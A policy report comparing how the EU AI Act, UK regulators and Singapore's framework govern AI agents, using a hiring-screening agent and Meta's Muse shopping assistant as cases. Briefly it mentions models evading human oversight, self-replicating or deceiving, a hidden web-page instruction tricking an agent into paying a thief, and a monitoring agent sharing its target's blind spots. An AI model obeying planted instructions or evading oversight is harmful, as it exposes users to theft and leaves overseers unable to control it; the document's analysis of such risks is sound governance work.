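Most agents contain a general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. Such a model can serve almost any purpose, so the Act regulates it by its capabilities. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A model enters this class if its training used more than a set amount of computation or if the European Commission designates it. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*,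 an official Commission statement, notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation, so agency counts directly here, unlike in the tiers for systems.

Nannini and colleagues point out that two sets of duties therefore apply when one firm builds an agent on another firm's model. The model's maker is responsible for the model, and the firm that sells the agent is responsible for the agent.

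Model providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Federico Faroldi, a philosopher who served on a working group for the code, finds in his 2026 policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that the code lists autonomous operation, long-term planning, evasion of human oversight and self-replication as sources of systemic risk. The code also covers a model's tendencies, such as deception and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. Its remedies include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages.

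Someone at the company then has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires each provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The provider must also take steps to ensure that these people adopt "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk". That phrase allows for weighing benefits but doesn't specify which benefits count or how much. The European Parliament's briefing notes that following the code also doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that comes with following an official standard.

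### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers an agent that reads job applications, scores each one against the job description, invites the ten highest-scoring candidates to an interview and rejects the rest.

The company's system for screening job applicants is an AI system under the Act, which defines the term to cover machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence their surroundings. None of the Act's bans covers ordinary screening, but the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace could apply if the company added a feature that guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews.

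Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The agent is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission justifies listing these uses on the grounds that hiring affects people's careers and livelihoods and that employers have more power and information than applicants.

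An AI system can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. Under the draft, the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant", and human involvement cannot change it. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to overrule it. The tool is high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. A level 1 assistant on the scale of Feng and colleagues, which suggests a ranking on request, therefore belongs in the same tier as a level 5 agent that rejects people by itself. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system from the tier.

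The Act does have an exemption for systems with little influence on the decision. A provider can use it if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- prepares the ground for somebody else's assessment.

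A system that converts CVs into a common file format would qualify for the exemption, but one that sorts them into "useful" and "less useful" would not. The provider must show that its system qualifies, and the Commission wants a narrow reading because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. No system that profiles people can use it. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work, and employers would buy this agent for that purpose.

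The company might try to avoid this by splitting the product into four agents, one each to convert files, extract qualifications, do the scoring and write the emails. The file converter, at least, might qualify for the exemption if it worked alone. The draft guidelines treat the four as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and they explicitly include "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing of substance to the decision. That seems the right rule, since otherwise any provider could escape the tier by splitting its product into separate agents. But a provider must then know what each agent passes to the others, which is difficult if the agents choose which tools and other agents to use while they work.

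From December 2027 the company will therefore need a risk management system, technical documentation, logs and a means for people to oversee the agent. The burden of proof is on the company, but the Act lets providers of hiring systems check their own compliance. A national authority can challenge the result later. Systems already on the market when the duties begin may be exempt for longer. Under the transitional rule that the European Commission describes in the draft, which still gives the old date of August 2026, the Act applies to such systems only if their design changes significantly. Makers of agents often replace the underlying model, so how long their systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

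An agent can also change without anybody redesigning it. If the screening agent keeps notes on past hires, it may judge applicants differently in June than it did in January. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and find it hard to say when it becomes a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that the provider did not plan for. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the Act already implicitly forbids one design of hiring agent. A developer could comply by freezing the agent's memory or recording what it learns, but the agent would then improve less with experience.

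### A general personal assistant

Another company offers a personal assistant that reads its user's email, keeps a calendar, fills in forms, books travel and pays bills from the user's bank account.

The Commission's statement on agents singles out two of the nine bans, those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and adds that compliance may require safeguards in the design. An assistant that wore down a confused elderly user until she bought subscriptions would be an obvious violation. The transparency duties also apply, so if the assistant telephones a restaurant, the person who answers must be able to tell that the caller is an AI. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the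 duties took effect.

Whether the assistant is high-risk depends a good deal on its advertising. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the company presents the assistant as good for everything and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of its purpose, and the whole assistant becomes high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if an advertisement shows a manager using it to sort CVs. The company can either accept the high-risk duties for the whole product or clearly rule out the listed uses in everything it publishes.

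If it rules them out, the owner of a small café can still ask the assistant to choose five of forty applicants to interview, and the model is just as capable of doing so. Under Article 25, anybody who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies this to tools such as ChatGPT, reasoning that the user defines the intended purpose by determining the specific use. The café owner could then be responsible for risk management and technical documentation for software she did not build and cannot inspect. But this reading does not fit easily with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to what the provider intends. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and will have to decide whether one careless request is enough to make a customer a provider.

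Excluding the listed uses would mostly hurt small employers, who cannot afford specialised software. Ordinary users would lose less, though it is unclear exactly which uses would be excluded. One system that the draft classes as high-risk helps employment agencies rank candidates and suggest vacancies to jobseekers. A personal assistant that picks out vacancies for its user does something similar, but on behalf of the jobseeker rather than the agency, and a cautious company might exclude that as well.

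The assistant's power over a bank account does not affect its tier, because paying bills is not on the list of high-risk uses. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. A tool for ranking three applicants for a weekend job would be high-risk, but the shopping agent from the earlier example, with its small chance of a £10 billion disaster, would not. Liu and colleagues' scheme would put an agent in the top tier just for being free to make payments. The AI Act would address the risk of the shopping agent's disaster mainly through the duties of the company that made the model, and only if that model counted as one with systemic risk.

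An agent that runs a business may do some tasks that count as high-risk and others that don't. According to Simon and colleagues, assigning shifts to the most punctual workers is a high-risk use under the draft, but allocating office space and lunch times is too minor to qualify. An agent for managing cafés could order any quantity of tomatoes without triggering the high-risk duties, but those duties would apply as soon as its provider advertised a feature for rewarding punctual staff.

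### Where benefits enter the law

The Act mentions benefits most clearly in Article 7, which sets the rules for changing the list of high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use if it falls in one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed (Better Regulation). The criteria include "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" for individuals, groups or society at large (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 7*). They also include how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, so autonomy matters when the Commission extends the list, even though it does not matter when a provider applies it.

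This provision oddly makes benefit one of eleven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether one risk is as large as another, although strictly speaking a benefit does not make a risk smaller. The Act does not explain how much danger a given benefit could offset. The Commission must compare a proposed addition with uses already on the list, not with people who do the same job. Taking a use off the list is harder still, because the removal must not lower the overall level of protection, whatever the benefits.

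The Act's requirement for providers of high-risk systems looks more like weighing. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the rule on risk management, requires that the risk remaining after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The article does not mention any benefit that could make a risk acceptable, whereas the EU's regulation on medical devices explicitly requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

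Suppose a large employer receives applications from 1,000 suitable people a year. Its recruiters wrongly reject 200 of them, and a screening agent would wrongly reject 150. A regulator who compared the agent with the status quo would count 50 more people getting a fair hearing. Under Article 9, the provider must instead ask whether wrongly rejecting 150 people is acceptable. If a redesign could cut the number to 140, the provider must also ask whether the redesign is technically feasible, whereas an economist would ask whether ten fewer mistakes justified its cost.

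People noticed the problem while the Act was being drafted. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article on the negotiations, called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable and supported European Parliament amendments that would have introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The final text of Article 9 keeps the word "acceptable" and leaves providers to define it, with help from standards that mostly do not exist yet. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that providers' discretion and industry's role in writing the standards could together weaken the limits on agents.

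Regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, are the most practical place to take benefits into account. Every member state should have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. A company that keeps to the plan agreed with the national authority and follows its guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. A trial of the screening agent could measure both numbers in the example, 200 and 150, and so provide the comparison that the Act does not require. Good results in a sandbox do not move a system to a lower tier, however, which leaves open what the authority should do with the comparison.

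### Do rights rule out weighing?

Prainsack and Forgó (2024), in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, criticise the Act for focusing on risk without considering benefits. They think this could hinder new technology and still fail to protect the public. Their description is slightly overstated, because Article 7 does mention benefits. But the Act seldom considers them, and a provider cannot move its agent to a lower tier by showing that the agent does a lot of good. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act does little to ensure that the benefits of agents are distributed fairly.

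Others think the approach already concedes too much to business. Leufer and Hidvégi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, observe that industry has celebrated it. Someone who starts from rights can reply to Prainsack and Forgó, much as Lord Leggatt did to his colleagues in *Shvidler*, that an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination should not be weighed against an employer's savings. Parts of the Act fit this view. Under Article 7, the Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and banned practices remain unlawful however convenient they are.

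This reply works well against an employer who wants to excuse discrimination because the agent is cheap. It works less well against a comparison with human recruiters, who also discriminate. If the agent treats applicants more fairly than the recruiters do, rights are at stake on both sides, and a rule that ignores the comparison leaves some people more exposed to the discrimination the law is meant to prevent. Legislators themselves weigh rights against other rights. In the European Union's amending law, they applied a proportionality test once, for everybody, to the newest ban, which covers AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The preamble defends the ban as a proportionate interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Its reasons include that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable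 people, and that providers of general image software need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

The lack of a benefit test also does less harm in the high-risk tier than it would in a permit system, because a company can still sell a useful hiring agent if it pays for the paperwork and testing. A benefit test would help most with agents that have large benefits but whose makers have small budgets, such as one that a charity builds to match refugees with jobs.

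### Whether agents defeat the tiers

Faroldi has a more basic objection. He argues that assessing a product's risk requires a stable intended purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and some knowledge of how likely and severe each harm is, and that none of these exists for a general agent. Such an agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs, so a purpose like "helping users" is too broad to guide an assessor, and any narrower one would misdescribe the agent. Anyone could list the few ways to misuse a coffee machine, but a coding agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. It also changes its surroundings when it sends emails and moves files, which changes the odds of later harm. He thinks better data and more careful testing would not fix these problems, because they are conceptual.

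Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Act's structure. They argue that the Act works only if a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and the law can assign responsibility to distinct roles. These assumptions become less reliable when the system acts and adapts by itself. They also doubt that the Act's measures of performance, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, suit an agent's work. Running a shop for a year, for example, has no single correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

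The European Commission holds that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Its legal reading is hard to dispute, and Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system. The critics also accept that the Act applies to agents, but they doubt whether intended use puts agents in the right tier, and the Commission's position does not address that objection.

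Faroldi's argument applies only weakly to the screening agent. Employers buy it for one task, its misuses are mostly familiar from human recruiters, and a tester can run thousands of applications through it and count the mistakes. Drift is a difficulty, but a provider can record and test for it. Most of the difficulty comes from generality, and an agent can be highly autonomous without being general.

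The criticism of classifying AI systems by intended purpose largely holds for the personal assistant. Under the Commission's draft, the same software changes tier according to how its maker describes it. This gives companies a reason to narrow what they promise, which may reduce some harm, but the draft does nothing about uses outside the eight high-risk areas.

The other two points seem too strong even for a general assistant. The law requires providers to consider only *reasonably foreseeable* misuse. An agent can have limits without having a fixed purpose. However it combines its actions, it cannot send money from an account it cannot reach, and a £50 cap on each payment limits the loss from any one of them. The odds of harm can be measured where the same danger recurs. The staged attacks that would test the shopping agent could also test the assistant, even if nobody can list every task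 users will set. But the odds of rare, unprecedented failures cannot be measured, and agents that write and run their own code come closest to being as open-ended as Faroldi describes.

The newest ban suggests that legislators can regulate without relying on purpose. It covers software that providers build to make the forbidden images, but also software that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome." A similar rule for agents might cover any agent that could foreseeably and repeatedly empty its user's account in response to a hidden instruction. Nobody would have to decide what the agent was for, but the rule would still depend on foreseeing the harm, so it would not entirely satisfy Faroldi.

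Faroldi does not think the rules for general-purpose models fill the gap. They still depend on a provider's ability to foresee harms before release, and the remedies in the code suit a system that answers and then stops. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so filtering its inputs and outputs may miss the harm. This criticism is fair for text filters but weaker for checks on actions, such as the classifier that blocks irreversible steps in Claude Code. Even so, a check on one step at a time could still miss a harmful pattern.

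Faroldi proposes treating narrow and general agents differently. In a closed setting, regulators could define risk as the expected number of times an agent breaks set constraints. If the screening agent rejected an applicant on a forbidden ground in 30 of 10,000 test cases and contacted a referee without permission in another 5, its score would be 3.5 violations per 1,000 applications. An official standard could set a maximum score. He wants the standards bodies to develop such measures and the code to require tests of whole sequences of actions. Both ideas fit the existing law and would improve it.

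For general agents, Faroldi wants something closer to the way law governs people. Developers would build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action, and not just as something to weigh against the expected gain. But he also holds that the inner states of such agents are so opaque that an observer cannot reliably tell real acceptance of a rule from mere compliance. A regulator could then never confirm that a developer had succeeded. The law handles this problem in people partly through punishment, but it is unclear what would count as punishment for an agent. Faroldi accepts that liability needs separate study and suggests compulsory insurance and a backstop duty on developers.

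Nannini and colleagues offer a more modest approach, based on their finding that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. The provider's basic task is therefore to list all the agent's actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Under current law, this list only helps a company find out which rules apply. It would also be a sensible basis for tiers, because an assistant that can only read a bank balance would rank below one that can spend the money.

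### Changing the list

The Act gives the Commission some ways to respond to evidence. It must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add uses, remove them or change the conditions of the exemption without a new law. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* recommends this kind of secondary legislation, along with more guidance, to keep the safeguards effective as the technology changes. The Commission has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

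These powers are narrower than the critics want. Any addition has to fall within one of the eight existing areas, so the Commission could list a new use of agents in hiring or education, but it probably could not list "agents that control a bank account", however strong the evidence of theft. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to do that. They can act quickly. They adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But most of its changes concerned missing standards and the cost of compliance, and none of the reasons given in its preamble for the delay concerns how agents behave.

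## The United Kingdom: existing laws and general principles applied to personal agents

Regulators in the United Kingdom apply the laws they already enforce, such as those on consumer contracts and personal data, to what AI agents do. The country has no equivalent of the EU law that sorts AI systems into tiers. Before selling an agent, a company decides for itself which of these existing laws apply and whether the agent complies. Regulators mostly examine that judgement after people have started using the agent.

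The approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked regulators to apply five principles in every sector: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. It chose not to write these principles into law. A company is legally required to be fair, for example, only where existing statutes demand some form of fairness.

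Later ministers continued to work through the regulators. In DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the secretaries of state for technology and business asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and report their progress every year.

Four regulators matter most for personal agents, which carry out tasks for an individual user. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commission (still known as the ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications, including online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no enforcement powers. The FCA says it plans no extra rules for AI so that firms can adapt as technology changes.

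### Five steps from tool to autonomous actor

*The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026), published in March, sets out the four regulators' shared thinking on agents and describes a five-step spectrum of autonomy.

| Step | What the system does | Example or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only what the user asks for in the moment | Summarises a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the action to the user | Uses a search engine or a calendar |
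| Operator | Completes a limited task from start to finish once the user authorises it | Submits an expense claim |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts | Needs human approval for high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little help | Has a budget limit and a kill switch |

The regulators drew on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but they grade the AI's role instead of the user's. Their "collaborator" is therefore a highly independent agent, whereas Feng's is the user of an agent with fairly little autonomy.

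An agent's step on the scale creates no duties, and the regulators state that the paper does not indicate policy. In March they placed most systems in use at the assistant or operator step and called the top two steps largely theoretical. By November companies were selling personal agents that worked across a user's email, shopping and travel accounts and asked for approval only before important actions. These agents were close to the paper's description of a collaborator. If Parliament had written the March assessment into law, that law might already have needed revising.

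The DRCF expects agents to help households by comparing products, watching prices over time, and switching or cancelling contracts, and thinks disabled people and those with limited English could gain most. But its figures come from office work. In a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant among 20,000 civil servants, participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and a study of customer support found that workers with an AI assistant resolved about 14 to 15% more issues per hour. Neither study tested an agent that spends a consumer's money. The civil servants also estimated their own time savings, and the trial with experienced programmers gave good reason to distrust such estimates.

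The regulators worry that an agent managing an inbox could give away passwords or confidential messages. An agent might also compare offers, accept a contract and pay so quickly that its user cannot follow. It might favour its provider's business partners, or make it hard for the user to switch to a competitor. The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before proceeding.

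### Muse reaches Britain

Muse is a personal agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. It can research products, buy them, book trips, chase refunds and send emails through the apps its user connects. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026, and by 9 November it had more than 11 million users there and in Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). The British version is for adults only and is free, with optional paid plans. Meta's British partners include Sainsbury's, Argos, Currys and easyJet, according to *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (Radar Digital, 2026). Muse can use the customer's account with some partners, for instance to repeat an order, and browses the websites of others.

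The regulators spent the autumn preparing for such products. The ICO issued a call for evidence in October. On 30 October all four issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers, and the letter was published the same day (DRCF, 2026). They told ministers that firms must meet their legal obligations before launching personal agents (KBY Technologies, *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). They also complained that although some firms had come forward early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

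Meta launched Muse in Britain eight days later, and three of the four regulators responded within hours. The CMA had been talking to Meta for weeks and announced that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer as a result. It did not say which clauses had changed or formally approve Muse, but it promised to examine how the agent works in practice. CMA (2026) acknowledged that personal agents could save people time and make services easier to reach, and said it expected similar products in the coming months.

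The ICO had also spoken to Meta before the launch. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) records that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that will let the regulator follow the technology, the user experience and the feedback. The FCA addressed the whole industry in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), setting out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

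*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse cannot yet read British users' bank statements or see their balances, investments or mortgage details, as it can for Americans. Meta said it would connect Muse to British banks only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. It also said Muse asks for approval before important actions and that a second "security agent" monitors it. The second agent adds less protection if it shares the first's blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did.

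### An agent that reads email and buys goods

Suppose a woman asks an agent like Muse to replace her broken washing machine. The agent finds the old receipt in her inbox, compares models at several shops, chooses one and pays. This errand could involve all four regulators.

| Regulator | Why the errand may concern it | What it could require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | A company offers the agent to consumers | Honest claims, clear information, fair terms, compensation | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
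| ICO | The agent processes personal data | Use of necessary data only, user control, security, an end to unlawful processing | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FCA | The agent may provide a payment or credit service | Authorisation, then good outcomes for customers | Unlimited fines for authorised firms; up to two years in prison for operating without authorisation |
| Ofcom | The agent may count as a search service | Assessment and reduction of the risks from illegal content, and protection of children | £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

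All these penalties come from general laws, such as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and the Online Safety Act 2023. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200bn, so the maximum fine of 10% would be about $20bn, although regulators rarely impose fines near that size.

The CMA would compare the agent with what its provider promised. If the advertisements say that the agent finds the best deal, but it favours shops that have a commercial arrangement with the provider, the company may have misled its customers by not disclosing this. A term that made the woman pay for every mistake, including those caused by faulty software, might also be unfair, and unfair terms do not bind consumers. The CMA had already issued guidance in March for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects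 humans to review these agents' performance regularly, including how they handle prices and refunds, and businesses to correct problems quickly when an agent breaks the rules.

The inbox is the difficult part for the ICO because it holds messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them, such as a sister who has written about her illness. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said that the "wider public", as well as users, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The sister probably cannot do either if she does not know that the agent exists. The data minimisation principle is a more practical safeguard because it limits a company to the data it needs for a given purpose. The provider could have the agent search for the receipt and leave the other messages unread.

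The FCA's interest begins when the agent handles money. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Telling the woman what a washing machine costs is not on the list, but paying for it may be. If the shop offers instalments and the agent arranges the loan, the agent may also be acting as a credit broker. The company cannot avoid any need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's position that Parliament decides which activities are regulated, and that the FCA will use its powers against firms that carry them out without permission.

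The FCA has asked financial firms, such as the woman's bank, to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by an agent and what they might owe if they do. British law generally obliges a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks her agent into paying a thief, she authorised the agent but not the payment, and it is unclear how courts would treat that.

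Ofcom's role is the least certain. The Online Safety Act covers services that let people search more than one website or database, so an agent that compares several shops may fall within it. Its duties for such services mainly concern illegal content and harm to children, so they have little relevance to an ordinary purchase such as a washing machine.

### The firm judges first

Without risk tiers set in advance, the company makes the first assessment of risk and benefit. Data protection law is the most explicit about how to do this. Before a company starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write an impact assessment that covers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong and which safeguards would help. If a high risk remains after those safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it starts. Otherwise it can go ahead on its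 own judgement, though it must be able to show later that it complied.

A company may process some personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not override. The provider of the shopping agent could cite the time its users save as a benefit, but would have to weigh that against the sister's privacy. Because a search limited to receipts would keep nearly all of the benefit, the company would struggle to justify reading everything. Courts ask much the same question about less intrusive measures in a proportionality test, but here the company first assesses its own processing.

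Consumer law leaves less room for weighing benefits against risks. A false claim that an agent always finds the lowest price is unlawful even if the average user saves £60 a year. The company also cannot defend the claim by showing that people make more mistakes when they shop for themselves, because the law holds it to its own claims. The CMA has to prove the breach, whereas a firm that needs FCA authorisation has to show that it meets the conditions before it starts. The burden of proof for the same washing machine purchase can therefore fall on the company or the regulator, depending on which regulator is involved.

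Authorised financial firms must also satisfy the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires them to avoid foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial goals. A bank could breach the duty if its agent made it very hard to close a bad account, even if the agent never made an unsafe payment. The bank and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI.

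Regulators weigh some benefits and harms themselves when they decide which cases to pursue and what remedies to seek. Parliament gave the FCA a secondary objective in 2023 to support the growth and competitiveness of the economy, and a 2025 law requires the data regulator to have regard to innovation and competition. But none of the four regulators is responsible for assessing all of an agent's benefits and harms together.

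### How well the principles fit

The British approach adapts quickly. The CMA's March guidance concerned agents that businesses use on their customers. By November, the CMA had grounds under the same consumer law to press for changes to an agent that works for the customer, without anyone having to amend a statute or decide what Muse was for. The FCA's boundary also suits agents better than a list of intended uses does. Access to a bank account does not affect a personal assistant's tier under the EU's AI Act, but in Britain moving money or arranging a loan may require a licence, however the provider advertises the assistant.

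That boundary is a fairly hard rule, however, which complicates the case for principles. The most visible restriction on Muse in Britain is its lack of bank access, which Meta might need a licence to offer. Where general duties applied, Meta made unspecified changes to its terms and joined a voluntary scheme. This suggests that requiring permission changes a company's plans more than imposing a broad duty does. Muse is only one product, though, and Meta may have had other reasons to wait.

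Supporters can fairly say that general principles let regulators consider benefits. The CMA and the ICO both began by recognising what personal agents might do for people, and neither tried to stop the launch. But neither measured those benefits or said how large they would have to be to justify a given risk. The ICO's monitoring scheme could supply some of the missing evidence if Meta reported, for example, how often users reverse a purchase and how much time or money they save.

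This flexibility also creates uncertainty. The FCA accepts that its regulatory boundary can be hard to apply when a language model tailors its answers to a person's circumstances. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that an FCA board member warned in October that the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice from AI tools was becoming blurred. *FCA's Mills Review*, by the law firm Freeths, describes an FCA review that is considering whether some AI services have begun to resemble regulated advice. A large company can pay lawyers to study such questions, or leave a feature out until it has an answer, but a start-up with one product may be unable to do either.

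Dividing the work among regulators creates another difficulty. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that agents expose gaps that sectoral regulation was not designed to close. Such gaps could appear even if every regulator did its own job well. A shopping agent might save its users £60m a year but cause £25m of harm through leaked data, £25m through bad payments and £25m through misleading offers. The ICO, the FCA and the CMA could each compare the £25m in its own area with the £60m and conclude that the agent was worthwhile, even though the total harm of £75m exceeds the benefit by £15m. Regulators could also make the opposite error. If each demanded a safeguard that cost users £25m in lost benefits, each demand might look reasonable, but together they would eliminate the entire £60m.

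Joint work through the DRCF should reduce this problem, since the regulators can at least see one another's figures. The law firm Ashurst likewise advises companies to assess an agent against all the regimes together while still designing it. Some matters remain outside all four remits. Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, points out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could do more damage than one that buys the wrong washing machine, and the person harmed could not switch to another provider.

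The most serious weakness is probably that enforcement comes late. Muse gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks. If people in Britain adopted it at the same per-capita rate, about 1.8 million would have it by early January, while an investigation usually takes months. A fine can punish a company for a leaked inbox, and compensation can repay money, but neither makes the messages private again. Acting after launch is much easier to defend for reversible harms, such as an unwanted purchase, because it lets regulators learn from real use.

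The regulators' talks with Meta show that they can act earlier when a company cooperates. But apart from financial authorisation and the duty to consult the ICO about high remaining risks, British law gives them little power to require companies to talk to them before launch. Their letter to ministers suggests that persuasion has had mixed results. Requiring firms to send regulators a short notice before launching any agent that can spend money or read private messages would address this. It would cost firms far less than a licence, although regulators would still need staff to read the notices.

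### What firms asked for

Companies have mostly asked for clearer guidance on existing law. The DRCF invited views on agents in autumn 2025 and held discussions with firms in London and Edinburgh. In the summary DRCF (2026) published in April, firms asked the regulators for consistent standards across a user's whole journey and compatibility with the EU's AI Act and data protection rules abroad. Small companies and sole traders wanted help with time-consuming privacy requirements. Financial firms made a similar request. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that its members want targeted clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers apply to particular uses of AI, especially where an unregulated technology company is part of the supply chain.

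Firms suggested some useful limits on agents. One was that an agent's authority should expire once it has done its task, so permission to look for a mortgage would end when the customer has one. In the earlier example, the agent would lose access to the woman's inbox and card once the washing machine was paid for, so thieves could no longer exploit that access, with almost no inconvenience to her. Firms also proposed "Know Your Agent" checks, which would let a shop or bank identify the agent it is dealing with, and tiers of liability for the companies behind the agent.

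They opposed a single legal label that sorts systems into agents and non-agents. They wanted duties that increase with an agent's autonomy and depend on the setting, so that a financial agent would face stricter duties than a general office assistant. The idea is sensible, but it would bring back some of the classification that the British approach avoids. Regulators would have to decide how much autonomy each product has and where one set of duties ends and the next begins, and firms would have a reason to describe their collaborators as operators. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which could test such a scheme, but it has not set a date.

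## Singapore: limits on what an agent may do

Singapore has published roughly the kind of advice that firms in Britain asked for. The recommended safeguards increase with an agent's autonomy and depend on what the agent can access. Companies do not have to follow the advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented.

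IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts: limiting an agent's risks before deployment, keeping people accountable for it, adding technical controls, and equipping its users. Accountability means deciding in advance what managers, product teams and security staff are each responsible for, and setting out responsibilities in contracts with suppliers. The technical controls include testing the agent on whole tasks, then releasing it gradually with logs and alerts. Users should know what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees also need to keep practising the work the agent takes over, or they may be unable to do it when the agent fails.

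### What makes an agent risky

IMDA starts the first part by saying that a company should weigh an agent's risks against its benefits and consider whether ordinary software with fixed rules would do the job better. It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and lists features of an agent that affect each.

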